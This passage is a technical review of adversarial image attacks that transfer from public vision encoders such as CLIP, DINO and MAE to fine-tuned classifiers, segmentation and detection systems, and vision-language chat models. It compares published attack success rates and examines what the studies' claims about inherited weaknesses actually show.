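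The main experiment covered 90 classifiers, one for each combination of three parents, three fine-tuning schemes and ten datasets, with a budget of 10/255. The schemes were full fine-tuning, LoRA, and AdaptFormer, which attaches small adapters alongside the network's fully connected layers. The attack's success rate averaged 94.6%. The table compares it with Ban and Dong's perturbation and with NRDM, an older per-image attack that pushes apart the features of the clean and perturbed images at one fixed layer. Each figure is the percentage of test images misclassified, averaged over the ten datasets.

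| Attack | Parent | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream Transfer Attack | MAE | 94.8 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| | DINO | 88.1 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| | AugReg | 96.4 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| NRDM | MAE | 71.4 | 73.0 | 90.4 |
| | DINO | 82.5 | 91.4 | 94.6 |
| | AugReg | 93.6 | 93.0 | 92.6 |
| Ban and Dong's perturbation | MAE | 94.7 | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| | DINO | 23.0 | 48.7 | 56.7 |
| | AugReg | 34.4 | 45.6 | 47.8 |

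On average, the classifiers misclassified between 14% and 16% of clean images. The success rate of Downstream Transfer Attack is still above 90% when measured as the relative fall in average accuracy, which corrects for these errors. It is 92.0% for full fine-tuning and 94.4% for each of the other two schemes.

### Whether lighter fine-tuning leaves a classifier more exposed

Zheng and colleagues conclude that classifiers tuned with small added modules are more vulnerable than fully fine-tuned ones. They argue that because the original weights stay fixed, the features change less and more of the encoder's weakness remains.

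Their own attack supports this only weakly. The average gap between full fine-tuning and the lighter schemes is about two points, and nearly all of it comes from DINO. Within DINO, two of the ten datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers) account for about nine tenths of the gap. With AugReg, the order is reversed. The data also contain a discrepancy larger than the gap. For fully fine-tuned AugReg classifiers of base size, the average on the same four datasets is 95.1% in the main experiment and 88.3% in a later comparison of model sizes.

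Weaker attacks show the differences between fine-tuning schemes more clearly, because an attack that succeeds 95% of the time leaves little room for one scheme to look worse than another. Ban and Dong's perturbation fooled fully fine-tuned DINO classifiers on 23.0% of images and those with AdaptFormer on 56.7%, and NRDM's success rate rose similarly with MAE. Part of the rise for AugReg comes from the AdaptFormer classifiers making about five percentage points more errors on clean images, but this can't explain the rise for DINO. When Zheng and colleagues used a parent trained to resist attacks, every attack succeeded less than 45% of the time. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar clean accuracy on this parent, but the success rate was almost ten percentage points higher with LoRA.

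The effect therefore looks real, at least for attacks of moderate strength. To find its cause, Zheng and colleagues fed the same images to each parent and its fine-tuned classifier and compared their features at layer 8. The features were more alike under the lighter schemes, as the explanation requires, and more alike for perturbed images than for clean ones. The second result supports applying the triangle-inequality bound to perturbed images, at least at that layer.

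The comparison is still not a proof, because the schemes differ in more than how far they move the encoder. SVHN's house numbers look very little like ImageNet photographs, so full fine-tuning on them probably changes the encoder a lot. With DINO as the parent, the attack success rate on SVHN was 37.1% for full fine-tuning and 90.3% for AdaptFormer. With AugReg as the parent, the order reversed, with 89.9% for full fine-tuning and 76.9% for AdaptFormer. A cleaner test would keep one scheme and vary the learning rate, so that only the distance from the parent changed.

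### What carries over to CLIP

MAE, DINO and AugReg did not learn from captions, unlike CLIP, but the token-wise loss can be applied to CLIP's Vision Transformers without changes. The argument about lighter fine-tuning should also apply to CLIP, since it depends on how much of the parent a classifier keeps, not on how the parent was trained. If so, CoOp and linear classifiers on frozen features are the most exposed derivatives, because they keep CLIP's image encoder unchanged.

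The success rates may not carry over to CLIP. The vulnerable layers differed among three parent models, all trained on ImageNet, so these results don't show which of CLIP's layers are vulnerable. The success rate was also lower for larger models, and chat systems such as LLaVA use a large CLIP encoder. On four datasets, the rate on fully fine-tuned AugReg classifiers was 93.1% for the small model and 75.3% for the large one.

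In *AdvCLIP*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attack CLIP itself. Their threat model, which they call quasi-black-box, gives the attacker CLIP's weights but no knowledge of its training data or the downstream task. They also assume that users train only a linear layer on top, because retraining CLIP "would negate the benefits of choosing it in the first place". The target therefore contains the same encoder that the attacker used, and AdvCLIP tests transfer only to a new head on an unchanged encoder. Many classifiers fit this assumption, but DenseCLIP does not, because its builders fine-tuned the image encoder.

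The attack is a universal patch in the bottom right corner that covers 3% of the image. In a 224 by 224 image, that is a clearly visible square of about 39 by 39 pixels. A generator produces the patch from fixed noise, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish patched images from clean ones, which pushes the generator towards less conspicuous patches. The main loss moves the patched image's vector away from the vectors of both the clean image and its caption. Zhou and colleagues include the caption because an image's vector can move away from those of other images in its class and still match its original text.

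A further term attacks the relations between images. For each image *j* it computes how close every other image *i* is, as a share of the total:

$$p_{i|j}=\frac{2-(d_{ij}-\rho_j)}{\sum_{k\neq j}\big(2-(d_{jk}-\rho_j)\big)}$$

where *d* is cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) and $\rho_j$ is the distance from *j* to its nearest neighbour. If *j* has just two neighbours, at distances 0.2 and 0.8, their weights are 2 and 1.4 and their shares 59% and 41%. Training makes these shares as different as possible before and after the patch, so that images lose their old neighbours. Zhou and colleagues report that the main loss performs poorly without this term.

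The paper measures success as the fall in a score in percentage points, not as a relative fall. With patches trained on the NUS-WIDE dataset, classification accuracy fell by an average of 60 points over eight datasets and five CLIP encoders. The average fall on retrieval was 64.6 points for ViT-B/16, 47.7 for ResNet-50 and 27.0 for ViT-L/14. The paper concludes that Transformers are more susceptible than ResNets, but here ViT-L/14 was less susceptible than ResNet-50. With patches trained on Wikipedia images, ViT-B/16 is again weak, but the order of the other two reverses, with falls of 51.9 points for ViT-L/14 and 27.0 for ResNet-50.

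Attack results on models built from one parent may not hold for models built from another. Ban and Dong's perturbation fooled MAE classifiers on about 95% of images, but it lowered retrieval scores on CLIP by less than six points, even though the target used CLIP's exact encoder. An ordinary optimised patch lowered them by 9 to 30 points, and AdvCLIP's patch by 44 to 67. Only the two patches can be compared fairly, because a patch may completely replace the pixels under it, while a perturbation must stay within its budget. AdvCLIP also did poorly in later tests on encoders that were not used to compute it.

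### Choosing the wrong answer without knowing the classes

All of these attacks are untargeted. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, try to force a particular answer from a classifier whose classes they don't know. They pick a "threat image" $x_t$ and train a generator to give each picture its own perturbation, minimising

$$2\,\|f(x')-f(x_t)\|_2+\|x'-x\|_2$$

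If the features of *x'* matched those of the threat image exactly, any classification head on the frozen encoder would assign both images the same label. The attacker chooses the threat image but not the label. If the threat image shows a spider, the label can be "spider" only if the classifier has that class. Otherwise, it is whichever class the classifier assigns to spiders. Lei and colleagues count either outcome as a success.

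Measuring the distance between feature vectors works better here than comparing only their directions. With cosine distance as the first term, success on CIFAR-10 stayed at 100% for three of the six encoders but fell to 0% for two others and 11% for the last. The heads' outputs evidently depended on the length of the feature vector as well as its direction, as can happen with linear classifiers on unnormalised features.

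Most of the tests used ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10. With the encoder frozen, the attack success rate averaged between 61% and 100%, depending on which images the attacker and the classifier's builder used. Lei and colleagues then fine-tuned six of the encoders together with their heads on STL-10, another set of photographs. The success rate stayed at 99% or higher for five of them and fell from nearly 100% to 84% for the sixth, ReSSL. Lei and colleagues suggest the rates stayed high because fine-tuning changes an already converged encoder very little, but they did not measure the change.

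On CLIP's ViT-B/32, the success rate averaged 96% over nine combinations of datasets and ranged from 68% to 100%. The paper reports no corresponding result for a fine-tuned CLIP. It also gives no value for its perturbation budget and reports that putting more weight on the first term makes the perturbations noticeable, so these rates are not comparable with results at 8/255 or 10/255.

One of the paper's experiments can serve as a control for inherited weights. Lei and colleagues trained generators on four of the encoders and tested each generator on eight encoders that were trained by other methods and shared no weights with the generator's own. Success averaged 73%, compared with 100% on the generator's own encoder, and ranged from 4% to almost 100% across individual pairs. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that AdvEncoder's perturbations worked across training methods and training datasets.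 So most of the success on a frozen derivative in this experiment would have occurred without inherited weights. The 27-point gap is much smaller than the gap in the digit experiment of Zhang, Song and colleagues, perhaps because these encoders shared both an architecture and a training set.

### Frozen and fine-tuned video models

*From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu et al., AAAI 2026) compares frozen and fine-tuned video models under one attack. It assumes the attacker has the public encoder the target was built from, but doesn't know the target's task or data and can't query the target. The paper derives how the best perturbation step for the target differs from the best step for the public encoder. Only the head contributes to this difference if the encoder is frozen, but if it is fine-tuned, every block of the network contributes and the contributions multiply. The derivation doesn't give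 the size of the difference.

One attack on video encoders maximises the distance between clean and perturbed features. It also makes each frame's clean and perturbed features harder to match and neighbouring frames less alike. The attack uses VideoMAE, a video version of MAE, to compute perturbations with a budget of 8/255. Tests covered four systems that find when an action starts and ends in a video. Three use VideoMAE's frozen features, and the fourth, AdaTAD, fine-tunes the encoder.

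A plain iterative attack on the same encoder reduced the three frozen systems' scores on the Thumos14 dataset by 83% to 86% and AdaTAD's by 60%. The stronger attack reduced the frozen systems' scores by at least 99% and AdaTAD's by 92%. Thus, as with the image classifiers, fine-tuning protected considerably against the weaker attack but little against the stronger one. AdaTAD also differs from the other systems in design, so some of its advantage may not come from fine-tuning.

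The attack was less effective against chat systems built on public encoders. Perturbations computed on the encoder LanguageBind caused Video-LLaVA, a chat system for video, to get wrong 42% of the questions it had answered correctly, averaged over twenty kinds of question. The systems that detect actions from frozen features, by contrast, failed almost completely. This fits the earlier finding for LLaVA that a language model can be unaffected by much of what changes in an encoder's output.

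## One attack on CLIP tested against models for four other tasks

A weakness in CLIP's encoder matters more if it also affects models that use the encoder's features for other tasks. Hu and colleagues, at Oxford, computed perturbations using public CLIP-type image encoders, then tested the perturbed images on models for segmentation, object detection, captioning and visual question answering.

### Patch Representation Misalignment

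Their attack, Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), compares the clean and perturbed images at every layer of the encoder and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}}=\sum_{l}\sum_{p}\frac{f_l^{p}\cdot f_l'^{p}}{\|f_l^{p}\|\,\|f_l'^{p}\|}$$

where $f_l^{p}$ is the vector of patch *p* at layer *l* for the clean image and $f_l'^{p}$ the same vector for the perturbed one. Each fraction is a cosine similarity. On a 224 by 224 image, CLIP's ViT-B/16 has 196 patches and a class token, an extra vector that gathers information about the whole picture. With twelve layers, the loss is a sum of 2,364 similarities. In a convolutional network, PRM compares the vectors at each location of the feature grid. Downstream Transfer Attack minimises a very similar quantity, but only at a few selected layers.

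Like other feature-level attacks, PRM needs no task loss or labels. The attacker doesn't know which part of the image the target model will rely on, so Hu and colleagues treat each patch separately. If they joined all patches into one long vector, a few patches with large values could account for most of the change, and much of the image might stay nearly unchanged.

They chose direction over distance because they expect direction to carry most of the meaning in the intermediate features, as it does in CLIP's final image vector. Suppose a patch has the features (3, 4). Doubling them to (6, 8) moves the vector by a distance of 5 but leaves the cosine at 1, so it does not improve PRM's objective. Turning them to (4, −3) moves the vector by 7.1 and lowers the cosine to 0. Both changes would improve the objective of an attack that maximises distance, although the doubling may not alter what the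 patch means to the rest of the model.

The attack optimizes a separate perturbation for each image over 250 steps, with a budget of 8/255. At each step it resizes the image by a random factor between 0.75 and 1.25 so that the perturbation works at more than one scale. Hu and colleagues used two surrogates, a ViT-B/16 and a ConvNeXt-L, which is a recent convolutional design.

They compared PRM with two older feature-level attacks, adapted to the same surrogates. NRD, which Zheng and colleagues call NRDM, maximises the distance between clean and perturbed features. Dispersion Reduction (DR) makes the feature values less spread out. They also compared PRM with two output-level attacks, which maximise the training losses of the segmentation models SAN and DeOP.

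### What each target takes from CLIP

The 20 targets are eleven segmentation systems, six detectors and three captioning systems, two of which also answer questions. There are 26 networks if different sizes count separately. The segmentation systems and detectors are open-vocabulary, meaning the user can name classes in words, including classes that had no labels in training.

Hu and colleagues list a backbone for each target but explain how only a few of the targets use it. The usual designs of these systems differ greatly, but they don't confirm the details for the versions they tested.

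Most of the segmentation systems run a CLIP image encoder on the picture and keep its weights frozen. SAN attaches a small side network that reads CLIP's intermediate layers. In DeOP, ZegFormer and a baseline called ZSSeg, a separate network proposes regions and CLIP's encoder helps name them. FC-CLIP and TCL also use a frozen encoder, and MasQCLIP adds some trainable weights to one. The detector CORA and all three language systems (CapDec, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA) use a frozen CLIP encoder too. All these models inherit any weakness of the encoder directly, because they contain the encoder itself.

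CAT-Seg, SED and SegCLIP start from a CLIP encoder and train it further. They inherit whatever weakness survives the training.

The other five detectors probably don't run CLIP's image encoder. Detic and CoDet normally process the image with an ordinary ResNet-50 and take only the text vectors of the class names from CLIP. VL-PLM uses CLIP to produce training labels, and the system Hu and colleagues call object-centric-ovd trains its detector to imitate CLIP's image vectors. OV-DETR uses CLIP's vectors as queries that specify which class to detect. The study lists ViT-B/16 for all five, which is presumably the CLIP model that supplied the text vectors or training signals. Text vectors determine the head of such a detector but not its encoder, so they don't directly pass on a weakness of CLIP's image encoder. If the detector shares the weakness, it must have learned it from CLIP's training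 signals or developed it independently.

SimSeg, the last segmentation system, trains its own encoder with CLIP's method. It is a separately trained CLIP model, which makes it a useful comparison for the models built from CLIP.

### The main results

The table gives the scores before and after PRM for some of the targets. Segmentation scores are mIoU on Pascal Context with 59 classes, and detection scores are average precision on COCO classes that had labels in training. CIDEr, which can exceed 100, measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, with more weight on informative phrases.

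| Target and score | CLIP image encoder in the target | Clean | ViT-B/16 surrogate | ConvNeXt-L surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, ViT-B/16 (mIoU) | frozen | 54.07 | 6.13 | 30.81 |
| DeOP, ViT-B/16 (mIoU) | frozen | 48.65 | 5.69 | 14.83 |
| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-L (mIoU) | frozen | 56.99 | 24.80 | 0.93 |
| SED, ConvNeXt-L (mIoU) | fine-tuned | 60.87 | 26.11 | 10.44 |
| SimSeg, ViT-B (mIoU) | none, trained separately | 26.18 | 11.32 | 19.38 |
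| CORA, ResNet-50 (precision) | frozen | 36.81 | 7.13 | 3.39 |
| Detic (precision) | none, text vectors only | 51.10 | 20.12 | 15.37 |
| LLaVA, ViT-L/14 (CIDEr) | frozen | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA, ViT-L/14 (question accuracy) | frozen | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

With the ViT-B/16 surrogate, the attack success rate was 89% on SAN, 47% on LLaVA's captions and 30% on its answers. Hu and colleagues present such results as evidence that "child" models inherit vulnerabilities from their "parent". The comparisons between groups support part of that claim.

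SimSeg kept more of its score than the derivatives with the same encoder size. On COCO-Stuff, the second segmentation dataset, it kept 67% under the ViT-B/16 attack, while the seven other systems with a ViT-B encoder kept 9% to 27%. Among the detectors, CORA kept 19% of its score on the classes with training labels, while the five that probably contain no CLIP image encoder kept 38% to 41%. With the ConvNeXt-L surrogate, CORA kept 9% and the other five kept 28% to 39%.

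In both cases the models that run a CLIP encoder lost more, as expected if they inherit CLIP's weaknesses. But each comparison depends on one unusual model, and Detic and related models still lost about 60% of their scores even though they don't contain the encoder. Much of the damage to detectors therefore looks like general transfer between image models. CORA's encoder is a ResNet-50, so its extra losses can't come from sharing the surrogate's weights. Those losses suggest that encoders trained by CLIP's method share weaknesses.

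Under attack, all six detectors did worse on novel classes, which had no labels in training, than on labelled ones. The strongest attack, from the ConvNeXt-L surrogate, left 29% of clean performance on the labelled classes and 14% on the novel ones. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' reliance on CLIP's semantics to recognise novel classes. That is plausible, but detectors are usually less certain about such classes anyway, so a smaller shift is enough to change the answer. An attack through SAN's task loss also harmed Detic more on novel classes, leaving 68% of its score there and 77% on the labelled ones.

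### Whether the attacker had the target's weights

In their ablations, Hu and colleagues label both surrogates as trained on LAION, an open collection of image-text pairs, and report the same scores for them as in the main experiment. SAN, DeOP and most of the other Vision Transformer targets normally use OpenAI's weights. If the labels are correct, the ViT-B/16 surrogate was a separately trained CLIP model, and the attack that lowered SAN's score from 54.07 to 6.13 transferred between two encoders with the same architecture and training method but different weights. That would be worse for SAN's users, because an attacker wouldn't need the exact CLIP model SAN was built from. The result would also provide little evidence about the effect of inherited weights.

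The same problem applies to LLaVA and OpenFlamingo whatever the labels mean, because both use a ViT-L/14 and no surrogate had that architecture. An attacker who knew which encoder they use would compute the perturbation on the public ViT-L/14 instead, so the results for LLaVA may greatly understate the risk of reusing a known encoder.

The ConvNeXt-L surrogate allows a better test of shared weights. One version of FC-CLIP uses a frozen ConvNeXt-L trained on LAION data, so its weights are probably identical or closely related to the surrogate's. Hu and colleagues also repeated some attacks without random resizing. All scores below are mIoU on COCO-Stuff with the ConvNeXt-L surrogate.

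| Target | Clean | PRM, no resizing | PRM, resizing | NRD, no resizing | NRD, resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-L | 63.22 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 2.99 | 19.60 |
| FC-CLIP, ResNet-50 | 54.85 | 27.35 | 5.30 | 44.60 | 32.06 |
| SED, ConvNeXt-L | 49.57 | 35.35 | 5.65 | 46.03 | 29.51 |
| CAT-Seg, ViT-B/16 | 46.17 | 40.78 | 23.34 | 43.98 | 39.06 |

Without resizing, both attacks almost completely disabled the FC-CLIP model with the matching encoder, while NRD did much less to the other models. Two versions of the same segmentation system, trained for the same task but with different encoders, were therefore affected very differently, which is the study's clearest sign that shared weights matter.

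Resizing made both attacks more damaging to the other three models. It also made NRD less damaging to the matching encoder, since a perturbation that has to work at many scales can't exploit one scale as fully. PRM with resizing disabled all the convolutional targets, which hides the advantage of having the right weights. The strongest attack was therefore the least informative about inheritance, as it was for the fine-tuned classifiers.

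SED also normally starts from a LAION-trained encoder, but its builders fine-tuned that encoder. SED kept 71% of its score under PRM without resizing. Fine-tuning may have removed part of the weakness. SED may also process the picture at a different scale from the surrogate, a mismatch that resizing is meant to correct.

The study has no random-noise control, but NRD is a rough substitute. Without resizing, NRD left CAT-Seg with 95% of its score and SED with 93%, so a perturbation budget of 8/255 is not enough on its own to make these models fail.

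### Shared pre-training as the cause

Hu and colleagues tested whether CLIP's training on captions makes an encoder a better surrogate. They replaced each CLIP encoder with one of the same architecture trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and tested PRM on seven segmentation networks. With ViT-B/16, the networks' average mIoU fell by 62% when the surrogate was the CLIP encoder and by 30% when it was the ImageNet encoder. With ConvNeXt-L, it fell by 79% and 41%, respectively.

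The surrogate with CLIP-style training therefore produced attacks that did roughly twice as much damage as those from the surrogate trained without captions. The test doesn't show which aspect of the training is responsible, because LAION is far larger and more varied than ImageNet and the training objective also differs. Testing a surrogate trained to classify LAION images, or one trained on a small set of captioned images, would help separate these effects.

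When a classifier replaced the CLIP-type ViT-B/16 as surrogate, the damage from PRM halved, while the damage from NRD fell only from 20% to 16%. PRM, which attacks the direction of features, therefore benefits much more from CLIP's training than NRD, which attacks distance. Hu and colleagues expected this from an objective that uses only angles.

They also took a ConvNeXt-L trained on LAION and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. They call the result an even stronger surrogate, but it did more damage to only four of the seven networks, none of them among the three versions of FC-CLIP. On the FC-CLIP version with the matching encoder, the score under attack rose from 0.62 to 1.56, compared with 63.22 without an attack. Fine-tuning the surrogate on a different task therefore barely weakened the attack here.

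The attack transferred between different architectures. ZSSeg and ZegFormer both use a CLIP ViT-B/16, but the ConvNeXt-L surrogate lowered their scores slightly more than the matching ViT-B/16 surrogate did. ZSSeg fell to 6.31 mIoU instead of 8.26, and ZegFormer to 7.64 instead of 9.05. Hu and colleagues infer that encoders of different designs share many non-robust features, probably because of their common pre-training.

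But these two systems aren't pure Vision Transformers. In their usual designs, a convolutional network proposes the regions that CLIP then names, and a convolutional surrogate may be better at disrupting that network. This would also explain why the five detectors that probably use an ordinary ResNet-50 lost more performance when the surrogate was the ConvNeXt-L, even though the study lists them as ViT-B/16 models. Attacking the proposal network and CLIP's encoder separately would show which one fails.

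The target models sometimes made the same mistake on the same picture, such as reporting a person who wasn't there. This could mean that a perturbation adds a recognisable pattern to features that all the models use. Hu and colleagues mention a simpler explanation for detectors, which is that "person" is the most frequent class in the detectors' training data, so a detector may default to it when the perturbation disrupts its processing.

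### Task losses and feature losses

PRM's advantage over output-level attacks was large even within one task. When Hu and colleagues maximised SAN's own segmentation loss, SAN fell to 7.12 mIoU, but DeOP still scored 37.21 out of a clean 48.65. Maximising DeOP's loss instead left DeOP at 4.57 and SAN at 35.00, while PRM left them at 5.69 and 6.13. Both models segment images with a CLIP encoder of the same design, so a change of task can't explain why the attacks on their losses transferred poorly. Each loss evidently produced changes tailored to the parts of its own model outside the encoder.

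An attack that used SAN's own loss and had full access to the model harmed SAN less than PRM did. A well-tuned attack of this kind should be at least as strong as PRM, so the output-level baselines may be weaker than they could be, which may explain part of PRM's lead over them.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained a classification head and a segmentation head on the same frozen encoder, DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. They then compared attacks that used each head's loss with an attack that used only the encoder's features. The feature-level attack lowers the same cosine similarity as PRM, but only at the last layer and after subtracting the average feature vector.

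Their main tests fix the average size of the perturbation by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared change in pixel values. At their setting of 40 decibels, the root-mean-square change is 2.55 on the scale of 0 to 255. A perturbation that moved every value by 8 would have a PSNR of only about 30 decibels, so these perturbations are considerably smaller than PRM's budget allows. The results for the small DINOv2 encoder were as follows.

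| Loss attacked | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Classification loss | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |

The attack on patch tokens damaged each task almost as much as an attack through that task's own loss, which confirms Hu and colleagues' preference for patches over the whole-image vector. But the attack through the classification loss also removed most of the segmentation score, so output-level attacks can transfer well between tasks when the targets share a frozen encoder and have simple heads. This drop was partly superficial. In examples from the supplement to *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, the predicted outlines are almost unchanged after the classification attack, and only the class names are wrong. Because mIoU is averaged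 over classes, a wrong name lowers the score heavily even if the outline is perfect.

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, target a different part of the encoder. In a Vision Transformer, each patch gathers information from the others, and an attention matrix *A* records how much weight each patch gives to every other. Their loss multiplies the clean and perturbed weights entry by entry:

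$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atn}}=\sum_{h}\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{r,c}A_{h,r,c}^{\text{clean}}\,A_{h,r,c}^{\text{adv}}$$

Here *h* runs over the attention heads, which are parallel copies of this mechanism, and *r* and *c* run over the patches. *N* is the number of tokens, including the class token. The weights in each full row sum to 1. If a patch gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two others, their contribution before the attack is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Swapping the weights lowers it to 0.18, so minimising the loss shifts attention to patches that previously received little. A second loss moves the encoder's final embedding away from its clean value, and a combined attack uses both losses.

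The better loss depended on the task. On ordinary ViT-B/16 classifiers with a budget of 2/255, the embedding loss succeeded on 97.9% of images and the attention loss on 86.4%. On segmentation with a small DINOv2 encoder and a budget of 8/255, the attention loss did better, lowering mIoU from 0.420 to 0.008, compared with 0.026 for the embedding loss and 0.010 for an attack through the segmentation loss. Silva and colleagues argue that segmentation depends on relations between regions, whereas a classifier mainly needs a good summary of the whole image.

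In depth estimation, a model predicts how far away each pixel is. A task-agnostic attack using the attention loss raised the error from 0.49 to 1.50, but an attack on the depth model's own output raised it to 2.60. Task-agnostic attacks can disturb the features a lot without moving the output in the most harmful direction.

### Which layers to attack

PRM sums over all layers because its targets differ in which CLIP features they use. Hu and colleagues found that on CAT-Seg with a ViT-B/16, attacking every token at every layer reduced the mIoU from 46.17 to 4.23. Attacking only the sixth layer reduced it to 10.19, and attacking only the class tokens of all layers reduced it to 22.24. They point out that SAN takes its features from particular layers, and that CAT-Seg uses patch features to compute a similarity for each location. An attacker who chose one layer or only the class token could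 miss the features the target uses.

The results for the last layer alone are less reliable. Six of the seven scores are identical to those for PRM on all layers without resizing. One of the two sets is probably a copying error, so the ViT-B/16 figures can't show how much the extra layers or the resizing contributed.

The DINOv2 results in the supplement by Pulfer and colleagues show a larger advantage for attacking the last layer. Attacking that layer's patch tokens reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, compared with 72.6% for layer 5 and 18.7% for layer 3. The classification and segmentation heads in that experiment used the last layer's output directly, so an attacker gained nothing by also attacking other layers. PRM's approach makes more sense when the attacker doesn't know how the target uses the encoder.

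### Captions and answers when the encoder matches

Chat systems were PRM's hardest targets, perhaps because their encoders differed from the surrogate. Silva and colleagues attacked the captioning model BLIP-2 with perturbations computed on a CLIP ViT-L. At a budget of 8/255, the combined attack lowered CIDEr on COCO from 129.1 to 7.2, a success rate of 94%. PRM's rate on LLaVA's captions was 47%. Silva and colleagues describe their target in one place as a version of BLIP-2 built on a ViT-L, but elsewhere they link to the standard version, which uses a larger encoder from another family. The ViT-L version seems more likely, because the attack otherwise transferred poorly between encoders.

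Pulfer and colleagues obtained a similar result with PaliGemma, a Google model that connects a SigLIP encoder to a language model. Attacking the encoder alone at 40 decibels lowered the CIDEr score from 131.4 to 16.4. PaliGemma isn't built from CLIP, but the experiment shows that an attacker with access to a model's encoder can ruin its captions without using the language model.

These two results qualify the earlier finding for LLaVA, where a language model appeared to ignore many changes in its encoder's output. The model can still fail badly if the changes cover enough of the patch features. *VEAttack* (2025) uses this idea to attack chat systems through their image encoder. It lowers the cosine similarity of patch tokens, arguing that an attack on the class token reaches them only in weakened form. It also argues that distance is a poorer target, because an attack may put most of the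 change into a few features that the connector barely uses. This reasoning about the language model's input supports PRM's choice to target direction. PRM and VEAttack both fit a separate perturbation to each picture, whereas Huang and colleagues try universal perturbations on chat systems.

The attack reduced accuracy on question answering less than it degraded captions. Under PRM with the ViT-B/16 surrogate, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo kept on average 67% of their accuracy. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models can often guess an answer from the wording of the question. The results for PaliGemma are consistent with this. At 40 decibels, its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 41.6% on open questions but only from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions, which a model has about an even chance of answering correctly without seeing the picture.

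### How far the results extend to other encoders

The 2025 studies found much weaker transfer between different encoders than PRM achieved. Silva and colleagues computed perturbations on CLIP's ViT-B/16 and tested them on CLIP's ResNet-101. The combined attack pushed the correct caption out of first place for only 6.4% of images. OpenAI pre-trained both networks by the same method, so sharing a method doesn't guarantee transfer. The attack used no random resizing and targeted only the last layer's attention and the final embedding. Silva and colleagues don't report the perturbation budget for this test, but their main retrieval tests used 2/255, a quarter of PRM's.

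Pulfer and colleagues tested attacks between every pair of 18 encoders trained without captions. Transfer was mostly weak, and the exceptions tended to be between models from the same family. Attacking the largest DINOv2 model reduced the base-size model's accuracy from 90.5% to 57.1%, while attacks on other families left it at 85% or more. The smaller DINOv2 models were trained to imitate the largest, so a model can apparently acquire some of another's weakness this way. The same would apply to detectors trained to imitate CLIP. However, the DINOv2 models also share training data and design, which could produce the same effect.

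Better optimisation increased transfer considerably. With larger perturbations, at 32 decibels, plain PGD on the encoder iBOT reduced the accuracy of the base-size DINOv2 to 85.5%, while an attack that also transforms parts of the image at random reduced it to 39.2%. Random resizing had a similar effect in PRM, so differences between studies may depend as much on how they compute the perturbation as on what the encoders have in common.

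Finally, Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders to classify ImageNet, either fully or with LoRA, and attacked them with perturbations computed on the original encoders. Under the feature-level attack, the LoRA classifiers were right on 10% to 16% of images and the fully fine-tuned ones on 84% to 92%. This supports Zheng and colleagues' claim that lighter fine-tuning leaves a classifier more exposed, but it contradicts the success rates of 88% or more that their attack achieved against full fine-tuning. Pulfer and colleagues used smaller perturbations and attacked only the last layer, and ImageNet's training set has more than a million images, which gives fine-tuning plenty of opportunity to change the encoder. They did not test PRM, which attacks every layer at random scales, so it is unclear whether it would have fooled the fully fine-tuned classifiers.

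## Attacking CLIP and a derivative with the same perturbation

PRM and the attacks on fine-tuned classifiers need only a public encoder. An attacker who also has a derivative's weights can use the gradients of both models, and sometimes needs to. For example, a website might search its pictures with CLIP and screen them with a detector built on CLIP, so a perturbed image would have to fool both. Liu and colleagues proposed the attack MT-AdvCLIP for this situation.

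Liu and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic analysis of transfer between CLIP and its derivatives for dense prediction. Hu and colleagues had already tested attacks on CLIP against many such models in 2024, and *VLATTACK* (2023) claims to be the first study of attacks across pre-trained and fine-tuned vision-language models. Liu and colleagues' newer contribution is testing attacks in both directions, from CLIP to a derivative and from a derivative to CLIP.

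### Attacks computed on one model

The main experiment used OpenAI's CLIP for image-to-text retrieval and DenseCLIP for object detection, both with ResNet-50 encoders. Every attack had a budget of 8/255, and the images came from COCO.

| Attack | Detection mAP | Detection ASR | Retrieval Recall@1 | Retrieval ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | | 46.24 | |
| PGD on CLIP | 20.3 | 15.8% | 0.1 | 99.8% |
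| PGD on DenseCLIP | 0.0 | 100.0% | 42.08 | 9.0% |
| Joint optimisation | 0.0 | 100.0% | 39.1 | 15.7% |
| Dispersion Amplification | 0.02 | 99.9% | 42.32 | 8.5% |
| Co-Attack | 20.4 | 15.0% | 0.02 | 99.9% |
| SGA | 18.8 | 21.7% | 0.04 | 99.9% |
| MT-AdvCLIP | 5.1 | 78.8% | 0.24 | 99.5% |

PGD completely disabled whichever model supplied the gradients and did little to the other. Joint optimisation adds the two models' losses and runs PGD on the sum, which is how *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) defines a multi-task attack in general. It destroyed detection but hardly affected retrieval. (The scores in the table imply 15.4% for both the 15.8% and the 15.7%, a difference too small to matter.)

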